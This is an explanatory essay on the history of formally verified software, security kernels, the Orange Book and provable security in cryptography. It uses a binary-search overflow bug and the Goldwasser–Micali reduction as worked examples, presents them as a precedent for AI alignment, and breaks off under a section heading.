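# Verified software and provable security as a precedent for AI alignment

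## What robust and practical mean in computer security

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers and their data under the control of the people entitled to use them, even when someone is trying to take that control away. Since the 1970s, practitioners have mostly repaired flaws as people found them, which they call "penetrate and patch". A smaller group has tried to build systems in which whole kinds of attack cannot succeed, and to prove this mathematically. Patching is cheap enough for nearly everyone, but it never finishes. Proof gives much stronger protection, but for decades it cost more than almost any user would pay.

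AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it today works like patching. Developers test a model, find unwanted behaviour, and train against it. Computer security also had strong methods that took too much work to use, and some of them later became ordinary. Whether the same is likely to happen in alignment affects how much effort should go into guarantees now and how much into repairs.

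### A flaw in one line of code

Binary search is a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle it averages the lowest and highest positions still in play:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) contained a version of this program that he had proved correct and tested. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the line is wrong on real computers. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

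The bug occurs when the sum of low and high is too large to store. Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, so the largest it can hold is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, their sum wraps around to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, which is not a position in any list. A Java program then stops with an error, while a C program accesses memory outside the list, with unpredictable results. The bug appears only in lists of roughly a billion items or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

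The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system that a hostile party could exploit or trigger. Whether Bloch's overflow is a vulnerability depends on who can trigger it. If a website lets strangers upload lists of any length, one of them can crash the site at will. If only trusted staff supply lists, of a few thousand entries each, the code still has the bug, but the lists are too short to trigger it.

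A *threat model* settles such cases by stating what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) says that a threat model should identify the threats that concern the designer and explicitly rule others out of scope. Its model for the internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete, alter and forge messages. It also assumes that the computers at either end have not been compromised, because protecting a conversation when one of them has been is extraordinarily difficult.

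A *patch* is a change that removes a flaw from software already in use. Here one line is enough:

`mid = low + (high - low) / 2`

Bloch also proposed a separate patch for C, which he had to correct in 2008. An engineer at Nokia had pointed out that the patch was not guaranteed to work, because the C standard leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed integers overflows.

### Why testing cannot replace proof

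A current version of the program would probably use 64-bit numbers. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. Skipping invalid pairs, where a position is negative or low exceeds high, would reduce the time only by a factor of eight.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made this argument about a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in some tens of microseconds. Checking all 2^54 products would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every product to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of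 bugs, "but never to show ...". He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

Testers often aim for full coverage, meaning that the tests run every line and take every branch at least once. *seL4*, a paper on the proof of an operating-system kernel of that name, uses a fragment of C to show that such tests can still miss bugs. The fragment divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, achieve full coverage. But the fragment still divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, and when x is −1 and y is 0.

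A proof starts from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the patched line, it could require that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ M, where M is the largest number the machine can hold, the result is the average of low and high, rounded down, and no intermediate value exceeds M.

1. Since low is not negative, high − low is at most high, and so at most M. The subtraction cannot overflow.
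2. Half of high − low is no more than high − low. Adding low therefore gives at most high, and the addition cannot overflow either.
3. Because low is a whole number, adding it before or after rounding makes no difference. So low + (high − low) / 2, rounded down, equals (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

That proof covers every permitted pair of low and high, on a 32-bit or a 64-bit machine, including pairs nobody will ever try. The same proof fails for the original line because low + high can be as large as 2M, and this overflow is the bug.

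*Formal verification* is reasoning of this sort about real programs and designs, with a specification written in a language whose grammar and meaning are mathematically exact. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), on software in medical devices, contrasts a proof, which covers every execution the specification admits, with a test, which covers a sample. For anything longer than a few lines, people make mistakes in the proofs too, so they write them in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks each step. The kernel, which does the checking, is deliberately small. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels for its own language, written in different programming languages, so that a mistake in one need not recur in another.

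### What a proof leaves open

Bentley's program was wrong even though he had proved it correct, because the proof assumed that integers could be arbitrarily large, while machine integers have a limited size. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) notes that this can be classed as either proving the wrong property or relying on a false assumption, and that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. In either case, the proof applied to a slightly different program from the one people ran.

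The *trusted computing base* is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, which is often wrong or too weak. Computer Things gives the example of "leftpad", a small function that pads text with spaces to a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct, but their proofs concern the number of characters in the result. Users want the text to line up on the screen, which depends on fonts and on the rules for accented and combined characters. The core standard for those rules is 1,243 pages long. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified checkers for the output of other programs. It reports that reviewers found defects in the specifications, and that some of these defects were in the published standards the agents were working from.

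A specification can also be correct but narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a system that takes its specifications from existing test programs for software libraries. The resulting proof covers only the calls that the test program makes to the library, so it provides no assurance for other programs that call the same library.

For some goals, nobody knows how to write the specification. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives the example of software that should distinguish parks from birds. A person can convey the idea with pictures, but pictures are only examples, and a formal specification has to define the concept. A compiler is far easier to specify, because the requirement is that it always translate source code into machine instructions correctly. "What the user intends", the phrase at the centre of alignment, seems much closer to the parks and birds example.

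Compilers are part of the trusted base. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verification tool that relies on Clang, a widely used C compiler, so a bug in Clang could undermine its results. The tool's developers plan to revisit CompCert, a compiler that comes with its own proof, which would remove that dependence. The security firm Trail of Bits found a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. In the logic, a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position in a text is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction, and Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses it in a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of that theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The trick needed an optional feature that adds the compiler to the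 trusted base, and Lean lists that feature when a user checks what a proof depends on. Lean's developers patched the fault within five days.

A case almost identical to the running example appeared in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attacked the library using fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million runs, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. When n was close to 2^64, the sum wrapped around to about 23, and the program then read up to n bytes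 into a 23-byte space. Claude also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. Dijkstra's argument implies that 105 million clean runs cannot establish that the verified code is free of such errors, but the proofs held wherever they applied, and both faults were in code they did not cover.

Software also depends on the processor that runs it. *Granite* (2026) describes a proof about a processor design, which removes the detailed circuit from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes about 700 lines specifying how the processor should behave, a model of its memory, and the tool that outputs the design in the language chip engineers use. The proof covers only the design, so a chip can still have manufacturing defects.

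### Attackers choose where to look

A defender has to find and remove every exploitable vulnerability, while an attacker needs only one, according to UT Austin's lecture notes *Why Security is Hard*. The attacker also adapts. Microsoft's *What is it that makes security hard?* contrasts this with reliability engineering, where the "enemy" is a machine that does not change its behaviour to defeat the engineer. Bloch's overflow went unnoticed for nine years because ordinary users rarely had lists long enough to trigger it, but someone who had read the code and wanted to cause a crash would have made such a list on purpose.

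*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, illustrates the attacker's advantage with a hypothetical large product that has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total. The defender therefore has only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug, despite doing 10,000 times as much testing. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from its own inputs.)

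Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, but an attacker could make up for that with a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defence requires. Second, a single fix may remove a large class of bugs at once, as when a new compiler eliminates one common kind of memory error. Third, designers can make the security-critical part of the system small enough for people to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because a minimal trusted base makes applications harder to write, and operating system vendors compete for the developers who write them.

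Some practitioners reject the framing. *The worst truism in information security* argues that defenders don't need a perfect system, only one that costs more to break into than the attacker would gain. They can isolate parts of a program from one another, so that an attacker has to chain several flaws together. Monitoring for intruders also reverses the asymmetry, because an intruder must then avoid every mistake that would raise an alarm. This is a fair description of how most organisations defend themselves. But it depends on the defender estimating the attacker's costs correctly, and those costs have fallen now that AI agents search for flaws cheaply. A proof does not depend on that estimate, as long as the attack stays within the threat model.

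### Two separate scales

A method is *robust* to the extent that its protection holds against every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has tried. It is *practical* to the extent that people can use it on real systems without spending more money or losing more speed and features than they will accept. The table rates four common methods on both, using the faulty midpoint line as the test case.

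| Method | Effect on `(low + high) / 2` | Robust? | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Reveals the overflow only if a tester tries a huge list | Low: covers the inputs tried | High: works on almost any program |
| Patching | Removes the overflow after someone has found it | Low: covers the flaws already found | High: cheap per flaw, but without end |
| Type checking | Accepts the faulty line | High, but only for simple properties | High: automatic, whenever the program compiles |
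| Full proof | Exposes the overflow, if the specification uses machine-sized numbers | Highest, given a sound trusted base | Low: skilled labour, repeated in part after changes |

Type checking shows that the two scales are not exact opposites. A programmer declares that a function takes whole numbers and returns a whole number, and the compiler confirms this for all inputs with no extra effort. Computer Things points out that such a declaration is a specification, but a very weak one, because a function that should add one to its input but subtracts one instead will still pass. Checking a simple property can still be very useful. The Rust compiler checks *memory safety*, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not touch, provided that the sections programmers mark as exempt are correct. This is an example of Anderson's second escape, a single fix for a whole class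 of bugs.

Full proof takes far more work. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years of work for 8,700 lines of C. Cryptographers get a different kind of guarantee by showing that any successful attack on a scheme would also solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. Some of these guarantees add very little overhead to running the scheme.

People may not pay for a security method, even one they can afford, if it protects someone else. Anderson remarks that people who would happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

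## Penetration tests and the first attempts at provably secure systems, 1970 to 1995

In the 1960s engineers learned to make one computer serve dozens of people at once. Computers were too expensive for most people to have their own, so sharing spread quickly. Sharing caused a problem for the US military, whose users held different security clearances. If a machine stored Top Secret files and also served someone cleared only for Secret, its software had to keep that person from reading those files. Nobody could show that any existing software would stop a user who was deliberately trying to reach them.

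The Pentagon convened a task force in 1967, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. The task force thought existing technology was good enough for a "closed" environment, where cleared users sat at guarded terminals connected by protected lines, but not for an "open" one that included uncleared users and unprotected lines. The Pentagon classified the report as Confidential, although everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library. Marvin Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that, as a result, few people saw it. RAND reissued it for the public in October 1979.

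The Air Force protected secret files by buying separate computers for separate levels of secrecy, running secret work at night, or clearing every user for the most secret file on the machine. A panel it commissioned in 1972 estimated that these workarounds cost about $100 million a year. The panel proposed spending about $8 million over six years on a prototype that people with different clearances could safely share.

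### Why the panel rejected patching

That panel's report was *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) by James P. Anderson, a consultant (not the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson). Its threat model centred on a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. Designers of commercial systems had assumed that violations would be accidental, so their controls protected against mistakes but not attacks.

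The evidence came from "tiger teams", small groups that tried to break into a system with its owner's permission. No known tiger team had ever failed. Even so, Anderson's panel thought the teams were of limited use. Their results depended on who was on the team, and if a team did fail, the system's security would still be unknown, just as Dijkstra had said that testing can't show a program has no bugs.

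Fixing the flaws the teams found did not help much. In one case, the owner and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it after a successful break-in. The changes and testing took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

The panel estimated what each way of improving a system would cost the Air Force, and what an attacker would then have to spend.

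| Option | Cost to the Air Force, per system | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | "Blocked" |

On these figures, patching cost the defender $100 for every extra dollar it cost the attacker. The panel called patching futile for this purpose. The last row was a forecast, though, because nobody had yet built such a system.

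Schaefer saw the same pattern at the System Development Corporation, which sold penetration tests in the 1970s. A new team could usually break into a "corrected" system within a couple of weeks, often through a different kind of flaw. The patches introduced new flaws, and the teams learned to attack those first. Some clients dismissed the results, saying "no one would do that". Others accepted them, but a proper fix cost more than any one client could afford, and the manufacturers faced little demand for one. Schaefer openly says the researchers wanted to create demand for security research when funding was scarce. The break-ins were real, but this motive is a reason to be careful with the researchers' cost estimates.

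### The reference monitor

The panel instead proposed putting all the security into one small part of the system. It imagined a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or device. Each cell lists what the user or program in that row may do with the item in that column, such as read, change or run it. A *reference monitor* checks every attempted access against this table and refuses anything the table does not allow. The software that does this checking became known as the *security kernel*.

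The panel set three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
2. The system always invokes it, with no way round.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement makes the first two credible, because people can confirm that a mechanism has no gaps only if they can examine all of it. Ross Anderson later expressed the same idea when he suggested making the critical part small enough to find all its bugs.

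The panel checked GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke its monitor. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and tiger teams had repeatedly got past its protection.

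The panel wanted designers to start with a mathematical model of the security policy, prove that the model was secure, and then show that each more detailed version of the design still followed the model. Even a perfect monitor would depend on the system identifying its users correctly, guards protecting the building, and the hardware working.

The best-known model came from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula in the 1970s. Its first rule forbids a program from reading data above its own level. The second forbids it from writing to a lower level, because even a trustworthy general may run a program that contains hidden instructions from someone else. Without the second rule, that program could copy a Top Secret file into an unclassified one.

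### Breaking into Multics

Multics was the natural system to rebuild around a kernel. MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric had started designing it in 1965 with security as a main goal, and Honeywell later sold it. The Air Force wanted Secret and Top Secret users at the Pentagon to share a Multics system, and offered Honeywell a project to strengthen its security. Honeywell declined at first, saying Multics was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then attacked the system to test that claim.

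*Thirty Years Later* reprints Karger and Schell's 1974 report with their 2002 commentary. They attacked two machines, one at MIT and one at Honeywell in Phoenix, without privileged accounts on either, using computer time the Air Force had bought. They practised on a duplicate machine first, and then erased the traces of their work from the target's records. They succeeded, and thought one demonstration mattered much more than any single flaw they had found.

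This was a *trap door*, hidden code that opens the system to anyone who knows the key. They planted one in the copy of Multics at MIT that Honeywell used for development, and Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. The 1974 report hinted that it existed, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error response. Ordinary testing is almost useless against such code, which does nothing until someone supplies a key that a tester has no reason to guess.

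They also pointed out that a trap door in a compiler could insert more trap doors into every program it compiled, including new versions of the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A proof about a program's source code would not reveal this attack, which is one reason compilers belong in the trusted computing base.

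Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that Multics was significantly better designed than its contemporaries and could serve a closed environment where every user was cleared to at least Secret. They concluded that it would have to be rebuilt around a security kernel to serve an open one. Honeywell made smaller improvements and shipped them to all customers, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE also started work on the kernel. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop, and the kernel was never finished.

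Karger and Schell thought security had become worse by 2002. Many break-ins then used buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold. Multics had almost no buffer overflows, because its programmers mostly used PL/I, a language that made the mistake hard to commit, and its hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. Later systems were mostly written in C, which makes the mistake easy, and many didn't use similar protections available in their processors. Systems had also grown. The most privileged part of Multics took up 628 kilobytes in 1973, while the code and example policy of Security-Enhanced Linux, an add-on from the US National Security Agency (NSA), took up a roughly estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself. Organisations were connecting these weaker systems to the internet, a far more open environment than the one Karger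 and Schell had judged too dangerous for Multics.

### The Orange Book

In the early 1980s the Pentagon tried to create a market for secure systems. Manufacturers would build them, a new centre at the NSA would evaluate them free of charge, and government buyers would choose from a list of approved products. The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and they became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. The criteria were known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

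Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist and one of the authors, describes a dispute about its structure. One proposal would have let each developer choose requirements to suit the product. Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, argued that purchasing officers could not then compare products and needed a simple ranking. The authors settled on seven classes, each including the requirements of the class below it. The examples in this table come from the first draft, of May 1982.

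| Class | Main requirement | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed the rest | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to data | Unix |
| C2 | Records show what each individual user did | RACF, an IBM add-on |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces | GCOS, with security added |
| B2 | Labels cover everything, and designers look for hidden leaks | Multics |
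| B3 | A clearly separated core meets the reference monitor requirements | A redesigned Multics |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, with proof that it satisfies the security model | KSOS, SCOMP, KVM/370 |

An A1 proof covered the design but not the code. Programmers still had to translate the design into a working program, and the evidence that they had done so correctly came from testing and inspection. The draft had a further class, A2, that required proofs about the code itself, but it was dropped in 1983 because nobody could meet it. It took until 2009 for the seL4 project to prove that a general-purpose kernel's C code matched its specification.

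### What the KSOS proof established

*The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* (Perrine, 2002) shows what such a proof involved. Ford Aerospace began the KSOS project in 1978 to build a secure system that could run Unix programs. The Unix kernel at the time had about 10,000 lines and 48 system calls, the requests a program can make of the kernel. The designers considered that too large to verify, so they put a smaller kernel with 32 calls underneath a layer that imitated Unix.

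They treated the kernel as a machine that is always in some state, such as which programs are running, which files are open, and at what levels. Each call moves it from one state to another. The proof had two parts:

1. The starting state is secure.
2. For each of the 32 calls, if the state before the call is secure, so is the state after it.

By induction, every state the kernel can reach is then secure, so a finite proof covers any sequence of calls, however long, including an attacker's. The team split the specification into five pieces and gave them to the Boyer-Moore theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. With extensive human help, it proved enough of the required theorems to support an application for class A1.

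The result depended on what "secure" meant. In the 1980s John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system that responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest level and then granting the request. No program reads above its level or writes below it, because only one level remains. Every state is therefore secure under the two rules of Bell and LaPadula, yet every user can read every file. To exclude this system, the specification also has to limit how levels may change.

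The designers also had to deal with *covert channels*, ways of sending information through something that was never meant to carry it. Suppose a Top Secret program fills up the disk to signal a one and frees space to signal a zero. A program at a lower security level can read the message by checking for "out of space" errors. Schaefer reports that every system with several levels needed components to divide resources between them, and that attackers could always use these components this way, even when they worked exactly as specified. Partly for this reason, the researchers began calling such systems "trusted" instead of "secure".

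### The dispute over program proofs

In 1979, the year after work on KSOS began, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs could not provide the confidence their supporters expected. Mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs. They come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs get none of this attention because they are long and dull, and each concerns one program that may change next month.

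They also did not think automation would help. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "verified". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer has to trust the verifier, which is itself a large program.

The usual reply is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a machine's checking does not get worse when a proof is long and tedious. Also in 1979, Michael Gordon, Robin Milner and Christopher Wadsworth published a book on Edinburgh LCF, in which only a small core of the program could create theorems. The rest could search for proofs by any method, and a mistake there could not produce a false theorem as long as the core was correct. The small kernels of today's proof assistants follow the same general principle. People still apply the social process, but to the checker, which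 they examine once and then use for thousands of proofs.

This reply answers the worry about long proofs better than the one about specifications. A machine can confirm that a design satisfies Bell and LaPadula's two rules, but it took a person to notice that the rules permit McLean's absurd system. The objection about change also remained, because in the 1980s a new version of a system could require a good deal of new proof, written by hand by the few people who knew how.

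### Why so few people used the A1 systems

Several of these systems did work. Honeywell's SCOMP received an A1 rating in the mid-1980s. GEMSOS, a kernel for the processor family used in ordinary PCs, also reached A1. Karger and Schell report that it ran successfully on the open internet, managing security for private networks. Schell had helped design it. KSOS was the basis for several Navy and Air Force systems that passed data between networks with different levels of secrecy.

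The most ambitious commercial attempt was the security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers in the 1980s. It divided one machine into several virtual ones and ran Digital's ordinary operating systems inside them, so customers could keep their existing software. Karger, who worked on it, thought it had shown that a full commercial system could run on an A1 kernel with good compatibility. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, when it was nearly complete.

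The builders' retrospectives give several reasons for such failures, and only some of them have to do with proof.

**Slow evaluation.** Schaefer blames slow evaluation for driving manufacturers away. The Orange Book contained phrases that even its own authors interpreted differently. Each disputed phrase went through rounds of proposals and comments that took weeks to years, while the manufacturer waited to find out whether its design was acceptable. The rulings tended to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep". Many evaluators were recent graduates with less experience than the developers they were assessing. Some of the longest arguments concerned class C2, which required no proofs, so better-run evaluation could have removed much of this delay.

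The all-or-nothing classes also did damage. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system, met the A1 requirements for architecture and proof. But its kernel could not distinguish individual users inside each virtual machine, which the much lower class C2 required, so under a strict reading of the rules it would have received a D.

**Changing hardware and software.** An evaluation applied to one version of a product, and by the time it ended, the manufacturer was usually selling a version several releases newer. The centre found a way to update ratings without a new evaluation, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how to do this for class B2 and above. Sometimes evaluation took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the manufacturer gave up. Proof made this problem worse, because a change to the design meant repeating part of the proof.

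**Missing or awkward features.** A kernel small enough to verify lacks many features, and strict rules about classification levels make a system harder to use. ADEPT-50, an early system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and allowed access only to people who could see all of those files. Users regularly locked everyone else out of a file by accident, and sometimes themselves. Programmers had to write and compile software for KSOS on an ordinary Unix machine and then copy it across. Each crossing between the kernel and other software also took processor time, so a cleaner separation made the system slower.

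The Pentagon had created the standard but did not reliably buy products that met it. When the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a purchasing officer refused because only Multics qualified, which the officer considered anticompetitive. Other offices demanded A1 for systems that needed only B1, at a time when the approved list had nothing above B2. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on that list. The government also cancelled projects that were making progress. Perrine recalls that it cancelled a version of KSOS for the VAX in September 1988, shortly after the first user logged in.

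By the early 1990s, US arms regulations covered systems that exceeded class B2, so manufacturers needed government permission to sell them abroad. This policy, which had nothing to do with how well the systems worked, shrank an already small market. It most affected companies like Digital that sold computers all over the world.

These accounts come mostly from people who had spent years on the work, and they may underrate how little ordinary customers wanted it. Karger and Schell report that manufacturers said the market would not pay for strong security, while customers said nobody had ever offered them a mainstream product that had it. Honeywell included the Multics security improvements in the standard product and people used them, which gives the customers' view some support. But those improvements reached only B2, and Honeywell had added them to a system its customers already wanted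 for other reasons.

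## Provable security in cryptography, 1982 to 2001

While the builders of security kernels were struggling to find customers, cryptographers developed a different kind of proof. An encryption scheme is easier to study than a kernel because it fits in a few lines of mathematics rather than thousands of lines of code, so people can examine all of it.

Until the 1980s, cryptographers judged their schemes much as tiger teams judged operating systems. A designer published a scheme, other people attacked it, and the designer repaired it or gave up. Some basic components held up well, including DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, and RSA, a method published in 1978 for encrypting with a key that anyone may know. Problems arose in the complete schemes people built from these components. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) explains that a badly designed scheme can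 be insecure even when the component inside it is sound.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, so a programmer might cut a long file into 64-bit blocks and encrypt each one separately with the same key. Identical blocks then produce identical ciphertext, the encrypted output, and an eavesdropper can see where the file repeats. This flaw comes from how the programmer used DES rather than from DES itself. Other flaws were much harder to see. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published protocols that let computers confirm each other's identity, and an attack on one of them went unnoticed until Gavin Lowe found it 17 years later.

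### Secure encryption as a game

In RSA, the receiver multiplies two large primes, publishes the product n and an exponent e, and keeps the primes secret. To encrypt a number, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by n and sends the remainder. Anyone can do this, but nobody knew an efficient way to undo it without the primes. Cryptographers call such a function a *trapdoor function*.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that a trapdoor function alone does not keep messages secret. It may be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences, and it may hide a message as a whole but reveal part of it. Richard Lipton had already shown such a partial leak in a scheme for playing poker over the telephone, where players could work out one bit of information about cards they were not supposed to see.

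Goldwasser and Micali, who did the work as students at Berkeley and first presented it in 1982, defined security in a way that rules out all such leaks. In modern terms, their definition is a game:

1. The attacker gets the public key and chooses two messages of the same length.
2. A referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

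An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, and the scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better. If the ciphertext leaked any feature of a message, an attacker could choose two messages that differ in that feature and win. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme that passes this test also has a property they called *semantic security*, meaning that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the attacker could also compute without the ciphertext. For example, if 70% of a company's replies are "no", an eavesdropper who always guesses "no" is right 70% of the time, and seeing the ciphertext must not improve on that.

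An attacker can win this game against plain RSA, because the same message always gives the same ciphertext. The attacker encrypts both messages with the public key and checks which result matches the ciphertext they were given. A secure scheme therefore has to use randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

The game serves as the specification by describing what an attacker must be unable to do. Bellare thinks writing such a definition is probably the central step in this kind of work, although it involves no proof. Bell and LaPadula's rules had described how a secure system should behave, and McLean's absurd system could obey them while protecting nothing.

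An earlier result by Michael Rabin shows why the definition mattered. In 1979 he proved that decrypting messages in a variant of RSA was as hard as factoring n. Baignères calls this variant the first provably secure cryptosystem in *Provable Security in Cryptography* (2007). But the proof works only if the possible messages are dense among the numbers below n, and real messages, such as English sentences, are a tiny fraction of those numbers, so someone might be able to decrypt every English sentence without being able to factor n.

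### A reduction step by step

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme uses squares modulo n, which are the remainders left when square numbers are divided by n. For example, the primes 7 and 11 give n = 77, and 23 is a square modulo 77 because 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77.

The receiver publishes n, here 77, and one non-square, here 6. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and takes the remainder on division by 77. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. For example, 10² = 100 leaves 23, so 23 is one encryption of 0, and 6 × 5² = 150 leaves 73, so 73 is one encryption of 1. The receiver can tell them apart by their remainders on division by 7. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and 23 leaves 2, which is a square, while 73 leaves 3, which is not.

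An eavesdropper, who doesn't know the primes, can use a quick test to identify some non-squares, but the scheme uses only numbers that pass this test, and exactly half of those are squares. The scheme's security depends on the *hardness assumption* that nobody can efficiently tell whether one of these numbers is a square without knowing the primes. Goldwasser and Micali could not prove this, because mathematicians had no way to prove that any problem of this kind is hard. Their evidence was that Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801 and nobody had found an efficient solution since.

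The proof is a *reduction*, which assumes that a program can win the game and uses it to solve the hard problem. Suppose the program chooses the messages 0000 and 1111. It answers "second message" for 60% of encryptions of 1111 and for 40% of encryptions of 0000, so it wins 60% of the time. Let z be a number that passes the quick test, and suppose we want to know whether it is a square.

1. Change the first message into the second one bit at a time: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111. Encrypt each of these many times with the public key, and record how often the program answers "second message".
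2. The rate rises from 40% to 60% in four steps, so at least one step raises it by 5 percentage points or more. Suppose it is 45% for 1000 and 50% for 1100.
3. Multiply z by a fresh random square. The result is a random square if z is a square, and a random non-square if it is not.
4. Build a ciphertext by encrypting 1, 0 and 0 for the first, third and fourth bits, and put the disguised z in second place. If z is a square, this is a genuine encryption of 1000. If not, it is a genuine encryption of 1100.
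5. Give the ciphertext to the program and note its answer. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a new disguise, 10,000 times in all.

If z is a square, the program will answer "second message" about 45% of the time, and otherwise about 50%. Over 10,000 trials, chance moves the rate by only about half a percentage point, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. An efficient program that wins the game would therefore give an efficient way to recognise squares. If the hardness assumption is true, no such program exists.

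The argument does not depend on how the attacker's program works, so it covers every efficient attack, including those nobody has thought of. This makes the scheme robust in the sense used here. Bellare compares the reduction to a "wrapper" around the attacker's program. He sometimes prefers the name "reductionist security" to "provable security", because the proof only shows that the scheme is secure if the assumption holds. This is useful because many schemes can rest on the same assumption, and mathematicians can concentrate on testing it.

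However, Goldwasser and Micali's threat model covered only an attacker who listens without interfering. Someone who can alter messages in transit can flip any encrypted bit, without knowing its value, by multiplying the ciphertext by the published non-square. In the toy example, 23 × 6 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 61 when divided by 77, and 61 decrypts to 1 instead of 0.

### Why the scheme was impractical

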